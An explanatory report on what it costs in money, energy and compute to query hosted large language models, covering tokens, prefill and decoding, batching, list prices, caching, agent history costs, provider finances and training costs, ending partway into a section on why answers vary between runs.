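# What it costs in money, energy, carbon and water to query large language models at scale, and how repeated sampling multiplies the bill

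## What happens when a program queries a hosted model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. The strongest ones are too large for an ordinary computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, called providers, run theirs on their own machines in data centres, and customers use these hosted models over the internet. Most people use a chat window, but a researcher usually writes a program that sends text (the prompt) to the provider's API, an interface for other software. The API returns the model's answer and a record of how much text to pay for.

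Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in the Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, define a query as a single prompt together with the single output that the model generates in response. One query costs little, but researchers send thousands of them in a study, and they often send each prompt several times because the answer can differ each time. The provider charges for these queries, and its machines use electricity to produce every answer. Generating that electricity and cooling the machines emits carbon and uses water.

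### Tokens

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four English characters per token, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. Google gives 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens for Gemini models.

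These are averages, and the ratio of words to tokens varies by language. "Red", "red" and "red" with a space in front of it can become different tokens. The same page can also come to more tokens in one model than in another, so two models with the same listed price per token can cost different amounts for that page.

Providers set separate prices for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model generates. If the provider can reuse its stored processing of an earlier prompt, the repeated part counts as cached tokens, which have their own price. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, a long stretch of working before the answer, and the customer typically sees either none of it or a summary. OpenAI and Google both bill this working as output, and Google charges for all of it even though its API returns only the summary. A customer can therefore be charged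 for thousands of tokens when the answer is one word.

A customer can count the input tokens before sending a request, using tools that both companies supply. The count is slightly higher than for the text alone because the markers between messages are also tokens. No one can count the output in advance, but the customer can cap it, and the usage record returned with the answer gives the actual count. If the cap is too low, a request can run out of tokens before any visible text appears, because the model's thinking counts towards the cap, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

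### Prefill and decoding

The provider's chips (usually GPUs, processors that perform a great many calculations side by side) handle a request in two phases.

In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel. For each token, it computes numbers that later steps will use to relate new text to old, and stores them in a working memory called the KV cache. In the second phase, decoding, the model generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the token just produced, so the steps must run in sequence. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 steps on any hardware.

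*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that the chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, while its memory speed limits decoding. At each decoding step, the chip has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) from memory, but it does only one token's worth of arithmetic with them per request. The paper also measured total energy, which rose in proportion to the length of the output.

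How lopsided is the split? Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, ran two small models on a single GPU, one request at a time. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and efficient serving software, an output token took about 850 times as much energy as an input token. At that rate a whole prompt of 500 tokens uses less energy than one token of the answer. (With less efficient software the ratio was between about 150 and 230, because prefill itself became expensive.)

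A very long prompt can use more energy than the answer, as when someone sends in a long report and asks for a one-line verdict. Ruf and Detyniecki found that with 112,000 input tokens, each output token still used about 750 times as much energy as each input token, so the whole prompt used as much energy as roughly 150 output tokens. They call input tokens effectively negligible next to output tokens even beyond 100,000 tokens of context, which is fair as a comparison of single tokens but misleading for a whole request.

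In *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of a mid-sized model from the French company Mistral on prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and fitted a formula to the results. One term grows with the square of the prompt's length, because prefill compares the prompt's tokens with one another. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, the terms that depend on the prompt alone account for about 3% of the energy at 10,000 input tokens and about half at 200,000. The prompt length at which prefill starts to use more energy than decoding depends on the model, the software and the length of the answer. For an ordinary test question of a few hundred tokens, answered in a paragraph or more, decoding uses nearly all of the energy.

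### Temperature and runs

At each decoding step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and then draws one token at random according to them. The setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the software picks the first about 73% of the time. Halve the temperature and that rises to 88%; double it and it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token wins every draw.

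Even at a temperature of zero, which should in principle give the same answer every time, results are not fully deterministic, according to the programming tutorial site Real Python. Several of the strongest models no longer let developers set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra, the top model in that family. Anthropic likewise tells users of Claude Fable 5.2, whose thinking is always on, to leave temperature out.

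In repeated sampling, researchers send the same prompt several times and keep all the answers, either to measure how the model behaves or to pick a better answer than a single try would give. One complete pass of a model over one question is a run, so a study with *N* questions and *R* runs of each sends *N* × *R* queries. Some interfaces can return several answers to one request, but OpenAI charges for the generated tokens in all of them. One of its older interfaces can also generate candidate answers that it never returns, and those use tokens too.

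### Batching, and the missing meter

Fetching billions of weights from memory to produce a single token would be a poor use of an expensive chip, so providers process many users' requests together in a batch. Each fetch of the weights then produces one token for every request in the batch. The usual form is continuous batching, in which a new request replaces each one that finishes. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) explains that batching saves energy because a chip's token output rises much faster than its power draw as more requests share it, so the energy per token falls until the requests' KV caches fill the memory.

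The saving is large. In tests of four models, *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) reports that going from one request at a time to eight cut the energy per generated token by more than 80% in nearly every configuration. (Batching has nothing to do with the batch discount, a lower price that some providers offer for requests they may answer hours later.)

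The same prompt sent to the same model therefore uses less energy when the chips are busy with other people's requests than when they are nearly idle. Customers can't tell from their token counts how busy the chips were.

The usual unit for this energy is the watt-hour (Wh), the energy of one watt drawn for one hour. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household electricity bill, is 1,000 Wh. The servers that Oviedo and colleagues model each have eight GPUs and draw at most 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, a server uses 10,200 Wh in an hour, shared among a great many requests. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that a typical text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 Wh, less energy than watching television for nine seconds.

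API customers get a bill but no figure for the electricity their queries used. Krupp and colleagues point out that customers can see the token counts and response time, but the provider does not disclose the hardware or its power draw.

Even the company hosting a model does not meter the energy used by a single request. Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google and had its internal records, measured the power used by whole machines. They matched the machines to the models they were serving, included the time machines stood idle in reserve, added the building's overhead, and calculated a figure per prompt. Any "energy per query" figure for a hosted model comes from a calculation like this one or from an outsider's attempt to imitate it.

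### Two formulas and an example study

Two formulas give the cost of a study:

Money = *N* × *R* × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Energy = *N* × *R* × energy per query

The token counts are averages per query, the prices are per token, and reasoning tokens count as output. The money formula leaves out discounts, such as the lower price of cached tokens when a program resends a prompt.

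The money and energy totals are both proportional to the number of questions and the number of runs, so ten runs cost ten times as much as one and use ten times as much electricity. After a study has finished, the researcher can fill in every term of the money formula from the usage records and the price list. In the energy formula, the researcher knows *N* and *R* but has to estimate the rest, which depends on factors including the length of the answer, the size of the model, the chips and how full the batch was.

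A hypothetical study of 1,000 questions shows how the factors multiply. Each prompt is 500 tokens long, or about 375 English words. In one version, the model gives short answers of 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. In the other, it reasons first and generates 5,000 tokens per question, most of which the researcher may never see. Each version runs either once or ten times. The token lengths follow those that Oviedo and colleagues chose to represent ordinary and long queries.

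| | Queries | Input tokens | Output tokens, short answers | Output tokens, reasoning answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1,000 | 0.5 million | 0.3 million | 5 million |
| Ten runs | 10,000 | 5 million | 3 million | 50 million |

The example gives every answer the same length, but real answers vary widely, and a few very long ones pull the average up. Oviedo and colleagues treat 300 and 5,000 tokens as the medians of exponential distributions, which have many short answers and a long tail. The mean of an exponential distribution is about 1.44 times its median. On that assumption, a researcher who budgeted for 5 million tokens a pass because a typical reasoning answer had 5,000 would pay for about 7.2 million.

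## How per-token prices become a bill

The money formula uses separate prices for input and output. Providers publish both in US dollars per million tokens, usually with a third, much lower price for cached input. Providers also charge the output price for reasoning tokens.

### List prices in December 2026

The table covers a top model from each of three large providers, one small model, and one open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. The first four rows come from three price lists, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as they stood in the last ten days of November 2026, with an increase that Google set for 1 December. The last row is what one customer paid, according to Wickham (2026), in *What’s the environmental impact of my AI usage?*

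| Model, dollars per million tokens, early December 2026 | Source | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google Cloud | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | Anthropic | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Wickham | 0.69 on average | included | included |

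The Kimi K3 figure is an average price across all the tokens that Wickham's coding software sent and received, not a list price. About 90% of those tokens were cached input, so a study that pays mostly for output would pay more per token.

In the other four rows, an output token costs exactly five times as much as an input token. That makes a bill easy to estimate: count each output token as five input tokens and multiply by the input price. (The ratio isn't universal. Google charges six times as much for output as for input on the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

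Prices also rise and fall from month to month. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, while its predecessor cost $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Gemini 4 Carbon's price doubled when a half-price promotion ended on 30 November, so a study budgeted in November and run in December would have cost twice as much as planned.

### The example study

At round prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, one pass over the 1,000 questions sends 0.5 million input tokens, which cost $2.50. The short answers total 0.3 million output tokens and cost $7.50, so the pass costs $10 including input. The reasoning answers total 5 million output tokens and cost $125, so the pass costs $127.50 including input.

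| Input and output price | Short answers, one run | Reasoning answers, one run | Short answers, ten runs | Reasoning answers, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $25 (round figures) | $10 | $127.50 | $100 | $1,275 |
| $8 and $40 (Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra) | $16 | $204 | $160 | $2,040 |
| $0.10 and $0.50 (Haiku 5.5) | $0.20 | $2.55 | $2 | $25.50 |

The choice of model affects the cost most here, with a factor of 80 between the second row and the third. The length of the answer comes second. At the round prices, doubling every prompt to 1,000 tokens adds $2.50 to a pass, while doubling the short answers adds $7.50 and doubling the reasoning answers adds $125. Each prompt would have to be 25,000 tokens long, or nearly 19,000 words, for the prompts to cost as much as the reasoning answers.

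In the reasoning version, the researcher pays mostly for reasoning tokens, which nobody reads. Across the reasoning runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), these tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost, and more than 99% in several runs of top models. The share depends partly on a setting, usually called effort, that controls how long the model works before answering. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, the share rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the next setting up. Small models also produce mostly reasoning. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on software that picks a model for each request, GPT-5-nano averaged 272 output tokens per query, of which 206 were hidden reasoning.

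All these totals depend on the average length of the answers, which is the least certain number in the budget. If a few very long answers pull the average up to 7,200 tokens, the reasoning pass costs about $183 at the round prices, not $127.50. A trial on a few dozen questions would give a better estimate than any rule of thumb, because the usage records show how many tokens the model generates on that material.

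### Discounts, surcharges and token counts

The listed rate applies to ordinary requests that the provider answers straight away. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud all discount batch requests by 50%. OpenAI also discounts eligible requests by 30% if it can take up to two hours to finish them, and by 40% if it can take up to eight. On OpenAI's fastest setting, Ultrafast, GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. The tokens for ten reasoning runs of the example study on this model would cost $1,020 as a batch, $2,040 at the standard rate and $6,120 on Ultrafast before the increase.

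Some models cost more per token when the prompt is very long. Above 200,000 input tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price doubles and its output price rises by half, and the higher rates apply to the whole request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a similar threshold of 272,000 tokens for that model. Providers seem to be dropping this surcharge for their newest top models. OpenAI's November price list has no long-context column, Google lists one price per model for the Gemini 4 family, and Anthropic charges the same per-token rate for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 9,000-token one on most of its current models.

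Haiku 5.5 is the exception among Anthropic's models. If a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, every price for the request rises fivefold, including the output price. A prompt of 100,000 tokens costs one cent, but a prompt one token longer costs five cents. Cached tokens count towards the threshold, even though they are cheap.

Token counts can also rise from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic warned customers that the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) in Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text than earlier tokenizers did. If the token counts of both the prompts and the answers in the example study rose by 35%, a reasoning pass would cost $172 at the same round prices.

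*Switchcraft* reports that Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query on average than GPT-5-nano, even though its input price was the same and its output price was lower. Qwen generated only slightly more output (299 tokens against 272), so most of the difference must have come from the input side, where two providers can count different numbers of tokens in the same prompt or cache different amounts of it. Ranking the models correctly by cost required running them and adding up the charges.

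Anthropic and OpenAI also charge for tools, including $10 per 1,000 web searches. If the model made one search per question, a pass of the example study with short answers would cost $20 at the round prices, excluding the tokens in the search results, which the customer also pays for. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the prompt. Both companies charge 10% more on their newer models to keep the processing in a particular region.

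Failed requests are usually free. Google charges only for successful requests, with an exception that matters for long reasoning. Since 13 November 2026, if a Gemini 4 request times out after its answer has passed 32,000 tokens, the customer pays for the tokens it can still retrieve.

### Ten runs with a cache

With caching, ten runs can cost less than ten times as much as one, because the prompt is the same every time.

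The provider charges a premium to store a prompt and a reduced rate each time it reuses the prompt. At Anthropic, storing a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most models, and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. With the five-minute cache, a customer who sends a prompt twice pays at most 1.25 + 0.1 = 1.35 times the normal price of one prompt, instead of 2 times. The one-hour cache saves money only from the third use, because storing the prompt already costs as much as sending it twice without the cache.

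On Fable 5.2, the input for ten runs of the example study would cost $40 at full price. With the five-minute cache, the first run costs $5 in input and the other nine cost 90 cents between them, for a total of $5.90. (This assumes that the repeats arrive before the cache expires, and that the provider will cache a prompt as short as 500 tokens, since providers have generally set a minimum length.)

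Caching cuts the cost of ten runs with short answers from $160 to about $126. With reasoning, the cost falls from $2,040 to about $2,006, a saving of less than 2%. Repeated sampling requires the model to generate a new answer each time, so caching does not reduce the cost of output.

Caching saves more when the prompts are long. Suppose each question comes with a 20,000-token document and the answers are short. One run on Fable 5.2 without caching costs $172. Ten runs would cost $1,720 without caching but $356 with it, about twice the price of one uncached run.

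### Why bills rise while prices fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games such as chess fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost an average of $0.30 per question, using OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. For a study of 1,000 such questions, the cost fell from $300 to $0.40.

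The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. They also caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect stand-in for what AI costs in the market.

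Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got a lower figure, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. They took the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark, multiplied it by the token prices of the day, and fitted the equation

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), a way of stretching a percentage so that the step from 90% to 95% counts for more than the step from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. Their data run only from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover fewer tests than Roodman and Bye's, so the two estimates needn't match. Both describe a fast decline.

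But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running the leading models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were getting bigger and reasoning for longer. Last year's performance now costs a fraction of what it did, but anyone who always uses the best model available, as researchers who study the frontier have to, pays more each year. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending per test.

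The price per token can rise even as the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To reach that score, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. Token use fell more than eightfold but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each output token cost nearly three times as much.

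So tokens per task can fall when the target stays the same, but in practice people raise the target or switch to models that reason by default. In the example study, going from short answers to reasoning answers multiplies the bill by 12.75 at unchanged prices, enough to cancel about a year of price decline at Roodman and Bye's rate.

### Agents pay for their history again at every step

An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. It might search the web, open a file, run some code and then decide what to do next. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the software around it typically resends the whole history each time. The same happens in a long conversation. Google Cloud says that its Live API, a service for voice and video conversations, processes and bills the tokens from past turns again in every new turn.

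Suppose the first prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *s* tokens to the history, counting both the model's output and whatever the tool returns. At step *k* the model reads *P* + (*k* − 1) × *s* tokens. Over *n* steps the total is

Input tokens = *n* × *P* + *s* × *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the first prompt is 500 tokens, as in the example study, and each step adds 1,000 tokens, the total input is exactly 500 × *n*² tokens, so a task with ten times as many steps uses a hundred times as much input. The table prices one such task on Fable 5.2, where the model writes 300 of the 1,000 tokens added at each step.

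| Steps | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 3,000 | $0.52 | $0.22 |
| 100 | 5 million | 30,000 | $41.20 | $3.18 |
| 1,000 | 500 million | 300,000 | $4,012 | $122 |

With caching, the provider charges the storage premium once for each new piece of history and the reduced rate each time the model rereads it, as long as each step comes before the cache expires. This cuts the cost of the 100-step task by a factor of 13. The number of tokens stays the same, however, so the cost of rereading the history still grows with the square of the number of steps. It is less than a cent at ten steps and about $100 of the $122 total at 1,000.

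Input makes up most of the bill for long agent tasks, so the usual advice to watch the length of the answers is wrong for them. On MLE-bench, which has agents compete in 75 data science contests, one pass with OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The imbalance can be much larger. Wickham spent $5,871 on coding agents between May and November 2026, including $2,510 on Claude Fable 5. That model read 1,440 million cached input tokens and only 0.3 million uncached ones, and it generated 7.3 million output tokens, so it read nearly 200 tokens for every one it wrote.

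Wickham's records for Claude Opus 5.5 show a bill of $245 for 368 million cached tokens and 3.4 million output tokens. Without a cache, the same tokens would have cost about $1,540. At November's list prices, the output comes to $68 and reading the cached tokens to about $74. The remaining $100 or so is probably the premium for storing new history in the cache.

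## What an answer costs the company that serves it

The price of a token has to cover the provider's costs, and whatever remains is its margin. The provider buys or rents chips, which lose value as newer ones come out. It pays for electricity, for a building with cooling, and for the hours when too few customers are using the machines. It also pays its staff, and it spent money on training the model before it sold any tokens.

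Companies with closed models don't publish most of these figures. The cost of serving an open-weight model is easier to estimate, because anyone can look up the price of the hardware it needs.

### Hosting Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest open-weight models. *How much do tokens really cost?* (Wickham, 2026) estimated what a company would pay to host it. Moonshot recommends at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and a server with eight costs about $550,000. Wickham assumed that the buyer borrows the whole sum for three years at 8% interest.

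| Item | Dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Loan for the server | 17,000 |
| Space in a data centre | 3,750 |
| Electricity | 700 |
| Bandwidth | 600 |
| Smaller items | about 950 |
| Total | about 23,000 |

Wickham took the server's speed from published benchmarks, which suggest about 6,000 tokens a second per chip. Eight chips at that rate process 48,000 tokens a second, or 124 billion in a 30-day month. No service is busy all the time, so Wickham assumed a load of 75%, which leaves 93 billion tokens. Dividing $23,000 by 93 billion gives $0.25 per million tokens.

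Moonshot and five other hosts charge an average of $1.13 per million tokens for the same model when a coding agent uses it, assuming 20 input tokens for each output token and 95% of the input cached. The cheapest of the 21 hosts on Wickham's list charges $0.59. On these figures, serving costs 22% of the average price and less than half of the lowest price.

The cost per token depends heavily on the load, because the loan and rent payments stay the same when the server is idle. At half load the cost rises to $0.37 per million tokens, and at quarter load to $0.74. A host that charges $1.13 per million tokens breaks even at a load of about 16%, while one that charges $0.59 needs about 31%.

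Wickham claims no expertise in hosting, got the data-centre price from Claude, and warns that the analysis may contain a deeper flaw. But renting eight chips at $4 an hour each also comes to about $23,000 a month, which is some reassurance. Wickham expects the server to sell for perhaps $150,000 after three years, and subtracting this from the monthly cost, which Wickham doesn't do, would lower the estimate to about $0.20. Including staff and training, which the estimate also leaves out, would raise it.

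The mix of tokens is a bigger problem for researchers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* replays real coding sessions, in which most of each request comes from the cache, and divides the cost by the total number of tokens, including cached ones. A cached token takes very little of a chip's time and an output token takes a lot, so $0.25 is far too low for a study whose tokens are mostly output.

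A rough correction is to assume that every kind of token costs the host 22% of its price. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so a million would cost the host about $3.30. One reasoning pass of the example study would bring in $76.50 at Moonshot's prices and cost about $17 to serve.

The cost also depends on the chip and the speed of the answer. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* compares two older chips running earlier and smaller Kimi models. At 37 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.73 on Nvidia's H200 and $3.32 on AMD's MI300X. At 41 tokens a second, the H200's cost rises to $0.83, since faster answers generally mean fewer requests share each chip.

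The loan for the server is about three quarters of Wickham's monthly total. Electricity is only about 3%, or less than a cent per million tokens. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports a similar pattern for a whole data centre. One that draws a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, costs $38 billion to build and equip, about 42 times the $0.9 billion it costs to operate each year.

### Revenue and compute at Anthropic and OpenAI

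For closed models, the best evidence is in company accounts. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), in October before selling shares to the public. A November amendment added results through September.

The table's 2025 figures come from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which relays Reuters' report on a draft of the prospectus. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and those for the third quarter come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

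| Anthropic, billions of dollars | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 0.63 |
| April to June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

"Compute and infrastructure" includes training and research as well as serving customers. Sacra therefore cautions that the ratio does not establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. But all of Anthropic's compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, so the compute that served customers must have cost less than that.

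The limit helps in judging estimates of the company's margin. Before the public filing, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%, which implies direct costs of 56 cents per dollar of revenue. The entire compute bill that quarter was 48 cents per dollar, so a 44% margin is too low unless Anthropic has large direct costs other than compute. Palazzolo reports a much higher margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The two margins may be based on different costs, and the compute total isn't enough to confirm either.

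Staff and other operating costs took about 27 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Pay in shares and charitable contributions took another 18. With compute, that adds up to slightly more than a dollar, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, or 3% of revenue. (The company's net loss for the first nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from changes in the estimated value of its financing, which cost it no cash.)

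OpenAI's finances are less clear. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

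These totals are weak evidence about OpenAI's API prices. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and the company offers a free version. Serving free users adds costs but no subscription or API revenue, so OpenAI could lose money overall while making a profit on every API request.

### What training adds

The cost of training a model depends on whether one counts only the final run, which produces the released model, or also the experiments, smaller trial models and failed attempts that come before it. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to final runs.

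An outsider can estimate the cost of a final training run by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price of a chip. Renting 50,000 chips for 90 days at $4 an hour each, the price Wickham found, would cost $432 million. These numbers are only an illustration, but the result is consistent with Wickham's figure for Kimi K3, which may have cost several hundred million dollars to train.

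The other approach starts from a company's accounts. Epoch AI divided up Anthropic's 2025 spending using figures from the news site The Information, which had reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models and had a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. That margin leaves 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers. Training and serving together come to $6.8 billion, about 7% less than the $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in the draft prospectus, a good match for an estimate made from press reports.

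The $4.1 billion covers a year of work on several models, so a single final run must have cost only part of it. Epoch AI compared the cost of final runs with total research and development compute for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. It took the totals from documents that the companies published before listing their shares in Hong Kong. The accounts in those documents stop before the end of 2025, so the annual totals are partly estimates.

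Training turns a low cost per token into a much higher one:

Full cost per token = serving cost per token + training cost / tokens served over the model's life

Suppose Kimi K3 cost $300 million to train. A host that charges $1.13 per million tokens and spends $0.25 on serving them has $0.88 left. To recover the training cost, it would have to serve 341 trillion tokens, which would keep about 600 of Wickham's servers busy for six months. If it served half as many, training would add $1.76 per million tokens and the full cost would be $2.01, well above the price. Most hosts of Kimi K3 didn't train it, so they can charge less than the full cost and still make money.

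Six months is a realistic period for a leading company to recover the cost of training a model, because customers soon move to a newer one. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, notes that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

The marginal cost of a token, the cost of serving one more, is lower than any of these averages. If a server has spare capacity, one more token costs the host little beyond electricity. Once its servers are full, the host has to pay for another, and the relevant cost is closer to Wickham's $0.25. People who argue about whether a price covers "the cost" often mean different costs.

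### The dispute over prices below cost

Industry critics suspect that investors subsidize every token, and that prices will jump once customers depend on the models. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving and that private lenders cover the gap. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as defending premium prices.

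Wickham thinks API prices fairly reflect cost, partly because many hosts compete to sell the same open model, though some of the cheapest hosts may be spending investors' money to win customers. PitchBook and Wickham could both be right. The lowest price for Kimi K3 is more than twice Wickham's estimate of the serving cost, but a host with older chips or a load below 31% could lose money at that price.

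Anthropic's pay-per-use API prices, taken together, were well above the cost of the compute behind them in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who paid by use brought in $26.3 billion, according to Sacra, while all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion, including training and everything its subscribers used. Prices could still be below cost for a particular model or customer.

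Before the public filing, Zitron objected that favourable accounting for compute had inflated Anthropic's projected profit, according to Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*. Cash flow is harder to inflate, although the timing of payments can shift it between periods. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in those nine months. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so over its whole life it has used up only about $10 billion of the money it raised.

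With training and every other expense included, Anthropic came close to breaking even. Its operating loss for the nine months was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, so it spent about $1.04 for each dollar it earned, compared with $2.76 in 2025. No comparable figures separate OpenAI's API from its other business, so the question remains open for OpenAI.

The clearest subsidy is in subscriptions. Wickham cites an estimate that a $200 monthly plan can provide $2,000 to $10,000 worth of tokens at API prices. If serving costs 22% of the API price, as in the Kimi K3 estimate, a subscriber who used the whole allowance would cost the company $440 to $2,200 a month. Light users presumably offset some of that loss.

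### Relying on today's prices

Anthropic would not need to raise its API prices much to cover its present costs. Prices about 3% higher would have eliminated its operating loss in the third quarter if customers had bought just as much. Ten reasoning runs of the example study on Fable 5.2 would then cost about $2,110 instead of $2,040. The same calculation for OpenAI in 2025 multiplies prices by 2.6, which would raise the cost of a $2,040 study to about $5,300. That is a very pessimistic allowance because it makes API customers pay their share of the cost of serving ChatGPT's free users.

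Future costs are harder to predict. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. That $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

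These commitments could push prices either way. A company that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them has good reason to cut prices when demand is weak, because each extra token costs it little. When demand exceeds supply, costs rise. Anthropic attributed its lower third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute bought at higher prices. Even so, it estimated that its own price cuts had reduced revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next.

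Open-weight models offer some protection against price rises. If every host of Kimi K3 doubled its price, a research group could still rent eight chips for about $32 an hour and run the model itself, but it would need enough work to keep them busy. One reasoning pass of the example study costs $76.50 at Moonshot's prices, which would pay for less than two and a half hours of rental. A study that relies on a subscription has less protection, because the same tokens could cost 10 to 50 times as much through the API.

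## Why answers vary, and how many runs are worth paying for

Running the example study's 1,000 questions once through Fable 5.2 with reasoning costs $204, and nine more runs cost another $1,836. Whether the extra runs are worth the money depends on why the answers vary between runs and what the study is meant to measure.

### Where the differences come from

Most of the variation is deliberate. The software draws tokens at random, and one unlikely draw can change the rest of an answer. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number called the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that someone who fixes the seed, the model, the prompt and the computing environment can reproduce a run exactly.

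Customers of a hosted model have little control over this variation. Several of the strongest models don't let them set the temperature. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI's customers say its seed setting is deprecated and never guaranteed identical answers.
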